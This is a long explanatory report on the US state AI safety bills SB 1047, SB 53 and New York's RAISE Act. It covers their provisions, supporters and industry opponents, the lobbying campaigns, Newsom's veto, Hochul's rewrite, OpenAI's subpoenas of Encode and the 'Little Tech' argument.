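# Industry opposition to state AI safety laws in the United States since 2024, and how far safety advocacy provoked it

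## The state bills and the groups on each side

Congress has passed no general law on artificial intelligence, so most American AI law comes from the states. In 2024 state legislators began writing bills to reduce the risk that the most advanced AI systems help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack. California's legislature passed such a bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California enacted a milder law in September 2025, and New York enacted a law that December. Many investors, AI companies and trade associations opposed these bills. They began by sending letters to legislative committees, and later also spent heavily on elections and campaigned in Washington, D.C., to override state law.

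The bills apply to frontier developers, companies that train AI models above a size set in law. The bills usually measure size by the number of computing operations used in training, and some add a test of cost or revenue. Much of the pressure for the bills came from safety advocates, people and groups who want laws or policies against catastrophic AI risk. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

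### Why the states acted first

When California took up its bill in 2024, no law required developers to test advanced models for safety, as *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) points out. Many developers had voluntarily agreed to test their models before release, in commitments that the White House brokered in 2023 and in a framework from a 2024 summit in Seoul.

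Trade associations replied that the federal government was already addressing the matter. Their letter, included in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's official analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), cited an executive order of October 2023. The order required developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security to notify the federal government and share their safety tests. The associations wrote that adding state rules would create a "patchwork", which became the industry's word for differing state laws that one company must obey. The order was less durable than a statute, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

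California had leverage that most states lack. Most of the world's leading AI firms are based there, and Kohler and Klaus note that its rules on carbon emissions and digital privacy have long shaped national policy. A state law can also reach companies based elsewhere. New York's, for example, applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Officials in both states cited the gap in federal law as a reason to act. Newsom wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews quotes a statement that describes the New York law as part of a shared benchmark for the leading tech states while the federal government "lags behind".

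### What sets a catastrophic-risk bill apart

Only a small part of state AI law deals with catastrophic risk. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, by his own count, in the session in which he vetoed the 2024 safety bill. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws the following year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Most state AI bills deal with everyday harms. In spring 2024, the bills before California's legislature included one requiring AI companies to label synthetic images, video and audio, including deepfakes, and another requiring companies to assess the software they use to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, lists companion chatbots and mental health treatment among the subjects of later state bills.

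A hiring law regulates how any employer uses software to screen applicants, while a catastrophic-risk bill regulates the few companies that train the largest models. Those companies' duties begin before they release a model, or under one bill before they train it, and don't depend on how customers later use it.

The main dispute of principle in the 2024 fight was whether to regulate models or their uses. Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting and put strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, answered with the example of a terrorist group that adapts a freely available model for an attack. Such a group would not obey California's rules for users, the blog argued, so the law has to act on the company that trained the model. Dean Ball, a policy writer who welcomed the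 veto, also disliked regulating uses. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* he warned that such rules end in paperwork for every new thing a business tries with AI. On weapons, the bill's supporters have the stronger argument, because no disclosure form will stop someone who is planning mass murder, but that does not settle whether the bill's particular duties were sound.

### What the three bills contain

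SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, was the strictest. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power, along with expensive adaptations of such models. Encode Justice, which backed the bill, said in spring 2024 that no publicly known model was yet that large. Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of one. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough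 capacity to train a covered model.

The bill's core duty was to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm. Kohler and Klaus observe that negligence law already demands reasonable care of anyone whose product might injure others. The bill added specific steps and gave the state power to act against a company that skipped them. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model just at the $100 million threshold. These fines applied only where a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, though the Attorney General could also seek injunctions and damages.

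After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of academics and policy experts to propose an alternative. Their June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, calls it the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation.

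SB 53 relies on disclosure. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of the risks it found. Its definition of catastrophe resembles the one in SB 1047, which would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In SB 53 the definition determines what a company must assess and report, but nothing in the law itself forbids the company from releasing a model it has found dangerous.

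The framework binds the company that writes it, because a developer that breaks its own published rules can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, so publicity is probably the stronger sanction. The developer may also change its rules if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

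New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. As passed in June 2025, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. It also covered some models made by distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

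Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that much of it be replaced. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the procedure, in which a New York governor signs a bill in return for changes that the legislature then enacts separately. Hochul's opening proposal was nearly a copy of SB 53, according to City & State (2025), a New York politics magazine, and legislators won back some provisions after industry had pressed for a weaker law. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

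The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer bans unsafe deployment, but it is still somewhat stricter than California's law. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and large developers must register with it, disclose their main owners and pay its costs.

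| | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 1, 2026) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended (in force from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, with over $100 million in total spending on such training | Same as SB 53 |
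| Catastrophic harm | Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model with little oversight; comparable harms | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from control | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, from such a weapon or from a model's unsupervised crime | Same as SB 53 |
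| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, testing, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework, report with each model, whistleblower protection | Published safety protocol, test records, safeguards, no deployment at unreasonable risk | Published framework, report with each model, registration with the state |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
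| Largest fines | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General, with the new state office for registration |

All four texts start from a threshold of 10^26 operations, which has critics on both sides. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis of the second California bill, acknowledges that a dangerous model may need less computing power as training grows more efficient. SB 53 therefore directs the state's technology department to recommend new definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them. Trade associations criticized the revenue test, arguing that a small firm can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company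 DeepSeek had done, and that a law about catastrophe should be based on the risk of the model rather than the size of its maker. Newsom's own expert group had given a similar warning. But the test spares small companies most of the paperwork, and supporters of both California bills had promised to leave startups alone.

### Who wrote and backed the bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored both California bills. He got the idea for SB 1047 at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future, according to a New York Times report quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog's author adds that a friend once explained AI risk to a state senator, who took it seriously.

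A California bill usually has sponsors as well, outside groups that propose it or help to draft it. SB 1047 had three:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of a research nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, founded. In 2023 the nonprofit organized a public statement, which hundreds of experts and industry leaders signed, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
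- Encode Justice is a youth organization that teenagers founded to campaign on AI.
- Economic Security California Action is a progressive group concerned with who gains from AI. Its main interest was CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that researchers and startups could use.

Astral Codex Ten credits the bill's three sponsors with much of its content and support. That account relies on anonymous sources on the bill's side, but the official record confirms who the sponsors were. Two of the three were clearly safety advocates. The early supporters listed in the Senate analysis were mostly AI safety organizations and small technology firms, but they also included an ironworkers' union and a few civic groups.

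By 2025 the coalition was wider. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, and the third sponsor was the Secure AI Project, a safety policy group. The state labor federation, the service workers' union SEIU and the children's media group Common Sense Media registered support. In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores later became a target of the industry's election spending.

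### Who opposed them

Nine trade associations were on record against SB 1047 at its hearing on April 2, 2024, less than two months after its introduction. They included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group. The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies at the expense of new ones. The best-known opponents joined as the bill advanced:

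- Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm with investments across the AI industry. Its campaign against SB 1047 was the most public one. Astral Codex Ten calls the campaign dishonest, which is an adversary's verdict, but also doubts that the firm had the most political weight among the opponents.
- Y Combinator funds and trains young startups. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, was among the bill's prominent critics.
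- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed SB 1047, and so did Google.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, opposed it too. Meta had released models that anyone could download and modify, and the bill made developers answerable in part for modified copies.

The industry was never united. Elon Musk and his company xAI supported SB 1047. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had reservations about an early version but became more supportive after amendments. It then endorsed SB 53 outright. In its letter of support, Anthropic said that a federal law would be better but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington", and it praised SB 53 for dropping SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favor the law. It already published its safety framework, and it argued in the letter that without SB 53 its competitors would have a growing incentive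 to cut back on theirs.

Four trade associations that had opposed SB 1047 in April 2024 took a softer position on SB 53, opposing it unless the legislature amended it further. They still called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

Opposition of this kind is ordinary legislative politics, but what followed went well beyond it. It included a public argument on behalf of startups ("Little Tech"), a push for federal preemption, which would let national law displace state law, and election spending aimed at individual legislators. Some of this may be counter-mobilization, in which a group organizes against others' attempts to constrain it. Other causes may also have contributed, since the trade associations already wanted one national standard in April 2024 and the states were passing dozens of AI laws unrelated to catastrophe. The question is which parts of the response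 safety advocates brought about.

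## Lobbying in Sacramento and Albany

Industry lobbyists failed to stop any of the three catastrophic-risk bills in the legislatures, but they had much more success with the governors. California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York's Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to rewrite nearly all of it. SB 53, the mildest of the three, was the only one to become law as passed.

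### An easy vote, then a public campaign

Wiener published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 to invite comments, and introduced the bill in February 2024. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 that May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Trade associations had opposed it since April, but mainly through letters to committees, the normal way to fight a bill in Sacramento. According to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), this changed in the weeks after the Senate vote, when "vitriol exploded" online and opponents began to press the Assembly.

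Midha (2024), a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, described "just how blindsided startups, founders, and the investor community feel" by the bill in the interview *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. Senator Wiener disputed this in an open letter of July 1, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that Y Combinator was among the first groups he had approached in 2023 and that he was still waiting for its detailed comments. He acknowledged that Andreessen Horowitz had become involved later. Both accounts can be true, since consulting an investment firm does not in itself inform the hundreds of founders it funds.

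In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who later welcomed the veto, blamed the way Sacramento makes policy. He argued that legislators first turned to safety groups because those groups "were the only ones who showed up". U.S. Senate forums with more than 150 participants, he wrote, had exposed lawmakers in Washington to other experts and calmed them, while California held nothing similar. His account fits the timing of the backlash, but the trade associations did show up in April, and the state Senate passed the bill anyway. The newcomers in June were investors and founders, who addressed the public as well as the legislature.

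In the interview, which Andreessen Horowitz published on June 19, Midha asked listeners to read the bill, call their Assembly members and post about it online. Two days later Y Combinator released a letter from more than 140 startup founders, which its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, presented as the voice of "Little Tech". The Chamber of Progress started a petition the same week. According to From the New World, a newsletter on the opponents' side, the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities that includes Meta and IBM, issued its own statement, and Andreessen Horowitz put up a website against the bill. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of the firm's campaign, reports that it also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. That choice suggests that the firm was already planning to lobby the governor.

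Large companies also wrote letters opposing SB 1047. Meta told Wiener in June that the bill would discourage it from releasing models like Llama, which developers had downloaded more than 300 million times. Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), written to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 6, predicted "severe unintended consequences". KQED reported that lobbying groups had mostly kept their complaints about California's AI bills inside the Capitol, with SB 1047 the one notable exception. In 2024, at least, the public campaign was a reaction to this bill and not to state AI legislation in general.

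The cost of lobbying against SB 1047 is hard to establish from official filings. Google reported a record of almost $11 million in California lobbying from July through September 2024, up from an average of about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of the year, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024). But $9.75 million of that went to two associations that were running advertisements against bills to make large platforms pay for news. Google listed more than 30 bills, with SB 1047 among its priorities, but did not report how much it spent on each. Amazon reported more than $918,000 for the quarter and Meta nearly $366,000, and those totals also cover all their lobbying of the state. Wiener said that Google's work against his bill in the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity" and took place much more online.

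### The disputed claims

The most notorious claim was that founders could go to prison. The Y Combinator letter said developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required developers to certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count.

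Andreessen Horowitz (2024) defended the warning in an August 2 letter to Wiener. The firm conceded that he was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct", but argued that company officers would have to swear to matters of judgment, such as how large a harm a model might reasonably cause, and could face charges for leaving out an unlikely disaster. Lawyers would then advise them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the documents less useful. This worry is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in the founders' letter, which was false. After the veto, Kohler and Klaus counted the perjury penalties in the bill's first version among its "arguably extraneous provisions". The penalties added little to safety and gave opponents a claim that, according to Politico, spread across the internet.

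Opponents also wrongly claimed that the bill demanded certainty. Midha said that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes, and a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that they would have to guarantee against misuse. Lovely points out that the bill required "reasonable assurance" and that its text at the time expressly said this did not mean full or practical certainty.

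Opponents were also wrong, or at least out of date, about the shutdown rule. Andreessen Horowitz argued that requiring a "kill switch" could amount to a ban on open-source AI, because developers cannot shut down copies held by other people. Wiener answered that the rule covered only models still in the developer's control, and that he had recently amended the bill to say so. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford AI researcher, nonetheless repeated the claim in an article for Fortune. Lovely notes that she did not disclose Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her AI company.

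The opponents had a stronger case that companies could escape the law by leaving California. The founders' letter said that firms elsewhere would be free of the burden. Wiener said that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz replied in a letter of its own that no sentence in the bill said so, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. In the same letter, the firm argued that SB 1047 burdened interstate commerce so heavily that it was unconstitutional. The firm could plead both points in court, but each weakens the other, because a law that companies can avoid by moving to Texas places little burden on the rest of the country.

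### The opponents' better arguments

Lovely criticizes the campaign but names Ball among the bill's good-faith opponents. Ball mainly objected that the bill would make developers liable for crimes other people commit with their models. Midha compared this to suing a carmaker over an accident in a car the driver had modified, and wanted "zero liability at the model layer". Wiener answered that anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer for negligence, whatever the model's size. He wrote that SB 1047 would let only the Attorney General sue, and only when a developer had skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

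Wiener was accusing others of describing the bill inaccurately, but his own description was also inaccurate at the time and fitted the bill's later text better. According to Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, until the August amendments the Attorney General could seek penalties from a developer that skipped the required measures even if its model had harmed nobody.

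Andreessen Horowitz also said that he exaggerated existing liability, since most software comes with a contract and courts generally refuse negligence claims for purely economic losses that a contract governs. This matters little for the harms at issue, because a bystander injured by a weapon has no contract with the developer and has suffered more than an economic loss. The firm had a stronger objection to the state's new powers, which included fines tied to the cost of training and court orders to shut down or delete a model. Such an order would also take the model away from other businesses that had built on it.

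The objection about open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, was harder to answer by amendment. A company that publishes a model cannot recall it or watch how people use it. Ball argued that each increase in liability would raise the risk of publishing, and that official guidelines would be based on controls that open developers cannot apply. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and a founder of the data company Databricks, predicted to The Markup that foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year of the bill's passage. Wiener exempted released models from the shutdown rule and offered the open-source community a seat on the board of the proposed regulator. Neither step removed the extra legal risk of releasing a powerful model, which follows from the bill's purpose of making developers hesitate before publishing a model that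 could help someone build a weapon. The two sides' underlying disagreement was about how likely such a model is, which determines whether the hesitation is worthwhile.

Many critics also thought that the science was too immature to base laws on. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a critique on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued similarly that leading researchers disagree about how to protect a model against misuse, which would make it hard for a developer to swear that its protections were appropriate. To get around this problem, Anthropic proposed that developers write their own safety plans and share liability for a catastrophe if a plan fell short of best practices in a way that contributed to it. Courts would judge the plan after the harm, by the standards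 that existed by then. The weakness of this proposal is that it relies on fear of a lawsuit to prevent an event that might kill thousands of people. Kohler and Klaus took a middle view and suggested that outside audits could themselves help standards develop.

### The August amendments and the veto

By August the bill's supporters worried more about a veto than about the Assembly. California's legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979, and Governor Newsom had warned at an AI symposium in May that a state that over-regulates could put itself "in a perilous position". A poll for the bill's sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, found 77 percent of likely voters in favor, though a sponsor's poll deserves some caution.

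In the middle of the month Wiener's team published a last round of amendments. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". The amendments limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, but expanded when the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a developer. They also dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, an agency that Andreessen Horowitz had attacked because it could have changed the bill's size thresholds from 2027.

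Obsolete reports that Anthropic got most of what it had requested. The company did not get weaker whistleblower protections, optional audits or the removal of cloud companies' duty to identify large customers. Some critics changed their minds, including Samuel Hammond, a think tank fellow who had opposed the bill and now called the result "very reasonable". But Anthropic was the only major developer that had offered support in return for amendments, so Wiener could have won over few others by conceding more.

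On the same day as the amendments, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. The first to sign was Zoe Lofgren, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley. She had earlier written that AI safety science was "still in its infancy". The members claimed that the bill would require companies to follow voluntary federal guidance that did not yet exist. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that the guidance existed and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it.

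Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then came out against the bill, citing both Li's article and her colleagues' letter. OpenAI followed with a letter that cited Pelosi and those colleagues. Lovely describes a chain in which contested claims gained authority as more prominent people repeated them. Ball saw the intervention of federal politicians in a state bill as a sign of how serious the problem was. Both readings can be right, but because the opponents relied on one another, the number of eminent opponents overstates how many had examined the bill independently.

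Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Hill also quotes his argument that "smaller, specialized models may emerge equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill targeted.

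Andreessen Horowitz had also called the thresholds arbitrary, but its partners would not have liked a bill that met the governor's objection, because it would have covered smaller models and with them the startups that opponents said they were defending. Newsom did not hold to the objection either, since a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. His stated reason therefore explains the veto poorly. Lobbying is an obvious alternative explanation, though nothing in his message confirms it. The concerns about innovation that he had voiced in May may also have contributed.

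### Why SB 53 had an easier passage

According to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, Newsom's expert group published a draft in March 2025, and its final report named whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and public disclosure as key instruments. Wiener's second bill followed that approach, which made it awkward for opponents to tell the governor it was reckless.

The new design also removed the basis for most of the opponents' earlier arguments. A company no longer risked a fine if a stranger misused its model, and open-weight developers did not have to control copies of theirs. The lack of agreed standards mattered less because each company would write its own framework. These changes help explain the trade associations' softer position and Anthropic's endorsement.

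OpenAI still fought the bill. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode (the new name of Encode Justice), says that the company asked Newsom to exempt developers from all of the bill's requirements if they work with the federal government on AI evaluations. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his charge that the exemption would have "gutted" the law. It also reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied Calvin's allegations in general terms. Such an exemption would have let a company replace a legal duty to the state with voluntary cooperation in Washington. OpenAI was also hiring lobbyists in California, as Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* reported that August.

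Andreessen Horowitz worked partly through the American Innovators Network, a group it backs. Over three months in 2025, the network spent more than $50,000 on more than 90 digital advertisements aimed at California, and it reported $40,000 of lobbying in the first half of the year. The Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported about $200,000. These figures come from Tech Oversight's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter by campaigners against the large technology companies, and they cover all the groups' work in Sacramento. Meta promised tens of millions of dollars to a new super PAC to influence state technology policy broadly.

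Two accounts credit the industry with softening SB 53 before it passed. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes significant changes "at the behest of" AI developers, and Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, mentions input from OpenAI and other large firms. Neither specifies the changes, but OpenAI did not get the broad exemption that Calvin describes.

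### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and on Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered his as he and his wife sat down to dinner, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). Encode had helped draft SB 53 and had criticized OpenAI's plans to restructure as a for-profit company. OpenAI wanted to know who funded the group and whether it had been in contact with Elon Musk, OpenAI's opponent in a lawsuit. The company also demanded all documents and communications about SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI", as *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports.

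Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill before publicly accusing OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon replied that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in litigation, and that the company wanted to learn whether Encode was working with third parties whose commercial interests conflicted with OpenAI's. Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode, had no part in SB 53 and had never spoken to the group.

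Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about money and about Musk, who had supported SB 1047. It explains less well why OpenAI demanded communications about a transparency bill, unless the company suspected that Musk was behind the bill. Fortune notes that OpenAI offered little evidence of a connection between its rivals and its critics. Such a demand is expensive for a group of three people, whatever the motive, but Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin thought this had saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

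### The RAISE Act and Hochul's rewrite

Bores tried to avoid another complaint about surprise. He told Transformer (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*) that he gave the leading AI companies an early draft in the fall of 2024 and a second in December, before he introduced the bill. Some replied with substantive comments. Venture capital groups in California chose not to, he said, and later became some of the loudest opponents.

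The legislature passed the act on June 12, 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Opponents then lobbied Hochul, who had until the end of the year to act. The Chamber of Progress asked her to veto the bill, calling it an "eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. The Computer and Communications Industry Association also wanted a veto, and the AI Alliance told lawmakers that the bill was unworkable. By August, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing the push for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Bores said that people from Andreessen Horowitz were phoning New York's members of Congress to ask them to speak out, a tactic also used in California. Anthropic, the industry's most frequent supporter of such laws, had reservations too.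 Jack Clark, one of its founders, thought some definitions were too broad or unclear and saw "a real risk to smaller companies".

Public records give a clearer picture of opponents' spending in New York than in California. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York. One firm promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting residents to speak for the cause and organizing online petitions. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google advertisements against the act alone cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance also spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 on advertising in the final weeks.

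These are modest sums for a venture capital firm that manages tens of billions of dollars. Bores, who supported the bill, also held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Ron Conway, a technology investor, and Tech:NYC, the local industry association, held fundraisers for her too. A super PAC released an attack advertisement against Bores the same week Hochul sent legislators her changes. An anonymous source told Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that the super PAC had "scared her", but this is a guess. Hochul's spokesperson said that campaign donations have no effect on her decisions.

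Hochul's first proposal, which nearly copied SB 53, struck out the entire text of the act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The final law kept most of her draft.

| | As passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No deployment | No ban | No ban |
| Who bears the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as proposal |
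| Safety plan | Detailed protections and tests | General approach to risks | Detailed account of how the company handles risks |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including evidence of increased risk | Within 15 days, once an incident has occurred | Within 72 hours, including a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

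The sponsors' biggest loss was the ban on deployment. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reports that Hochul's draft removed key provisions that the technology industry had opposed. Dayen notes that a Tech:NYC representative had recently told The New York Times that the group wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's SB 53. But Lapowsky's sources said that, in talks with legislators, Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, so on those points the governor went further than the local lobby had asked.

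The revenue test addressed the complaint about small companies, but it also exempted well-funded laboratories that did not yet have much revenue from the main duties. Safe Superintelligence, the startup of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, may be one of them. Hochul's draft also dropped the distillation clause, which legislators had written with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind.

Hochul's stated reason, in her signing memorandum, was that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the phrase, which resembles Clark's criticism. Vague wording is a good reason to clarify definitions, but a less obvious reason to cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million or drop the ban.

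The industry did not get the veto it had asked for, but New York's final law requires little of companies that California did not already require. The two states' rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's law lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, and its most important addition may be the new state office's power to write further rules.

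### Did narrower bills meet less resistance?

SB 53 drew less opposition than SB 1047, at least from the trade associations. The RAISE Act did not, although it too was narrower than SB 1047. It required no yearly audit or shutdown mechanism, and its sponsors had circulated drafts well in advance. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, the Chamber of Progress and the AI Alliance still opposed it, and again warned that it would ruin startups. Like SB 1047 but unlike SB 53, it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, with fines in the tens of millions of dollars. Opposition seems to have depended less on how many duties a bill contained than on whether the state could punish a company for releasing a dangerous model.

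Three bills are a small sample, and they differed in timing as well as content. SB 53 had a report by the governor's own experts behind it. By the time Hochul decided, opponents in New York could point to SB 53 as a reasonable alternative, which they could not do in California in 2024. Timing also mattered in the fight over SB 1047, where the large concessions came in August, two months into the campaign and after most companies had taken a public position.

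The milder bill, SB 53, did not calm every opponent. OpenAI sent its subpoenas in August 2025, while the bill was pending. That same month, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million in backing.

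## The "Little Tech" argument

"Little Tech" means startups, rather than large incumbents such as Google and Meta. The investors who campaigned against SB 1047 used the phrase to argue that rules for the biggest AI developers would end up hurting startups. The argument is weak against the safety bills' direct requirements, which do not apply to ordinary startups. It is stronger against the bills' side effects, and stronger still against other kinds of state AI law.

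### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "Little Tech" comes from antitrust politics. In Y Combinator's *Standing Up For Startups*, a video posted in June 2024, Garry Tan recalls first hearing it at a White House meeting with Tim Wu, who advised President Biden on competition policy. Luther Lowe, then head of public policy at Yelp and a persistent critic of Google, took Tan to the meeting. It was probably in November 2022, when Tan and Lowe visited Capitol Hill together, according to Axios' *Y Combinator hires Yelp veteran to lead public policy* (2023).

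By June 3, 2024, Tan was presenting himself as "the voice of little tech". In *Why YC went to DC* (Tan, 2024), he asked policymakers to protect open-source AI, admit more skilled immigrants, stop large platforms from favoring their own products and ban noncompete agreements, which keep employees from joining rivals. Much of this meant more regulation of large companies, but he wanted less regulation of AI and called fears about open models in the wrong hands "overblown". The founders' letter against SB 1047 followed less than three weeks later. Politico noted at the time that Y Combinator was stressing the harm to small companies even though the bill explicitly targeted the largest models.

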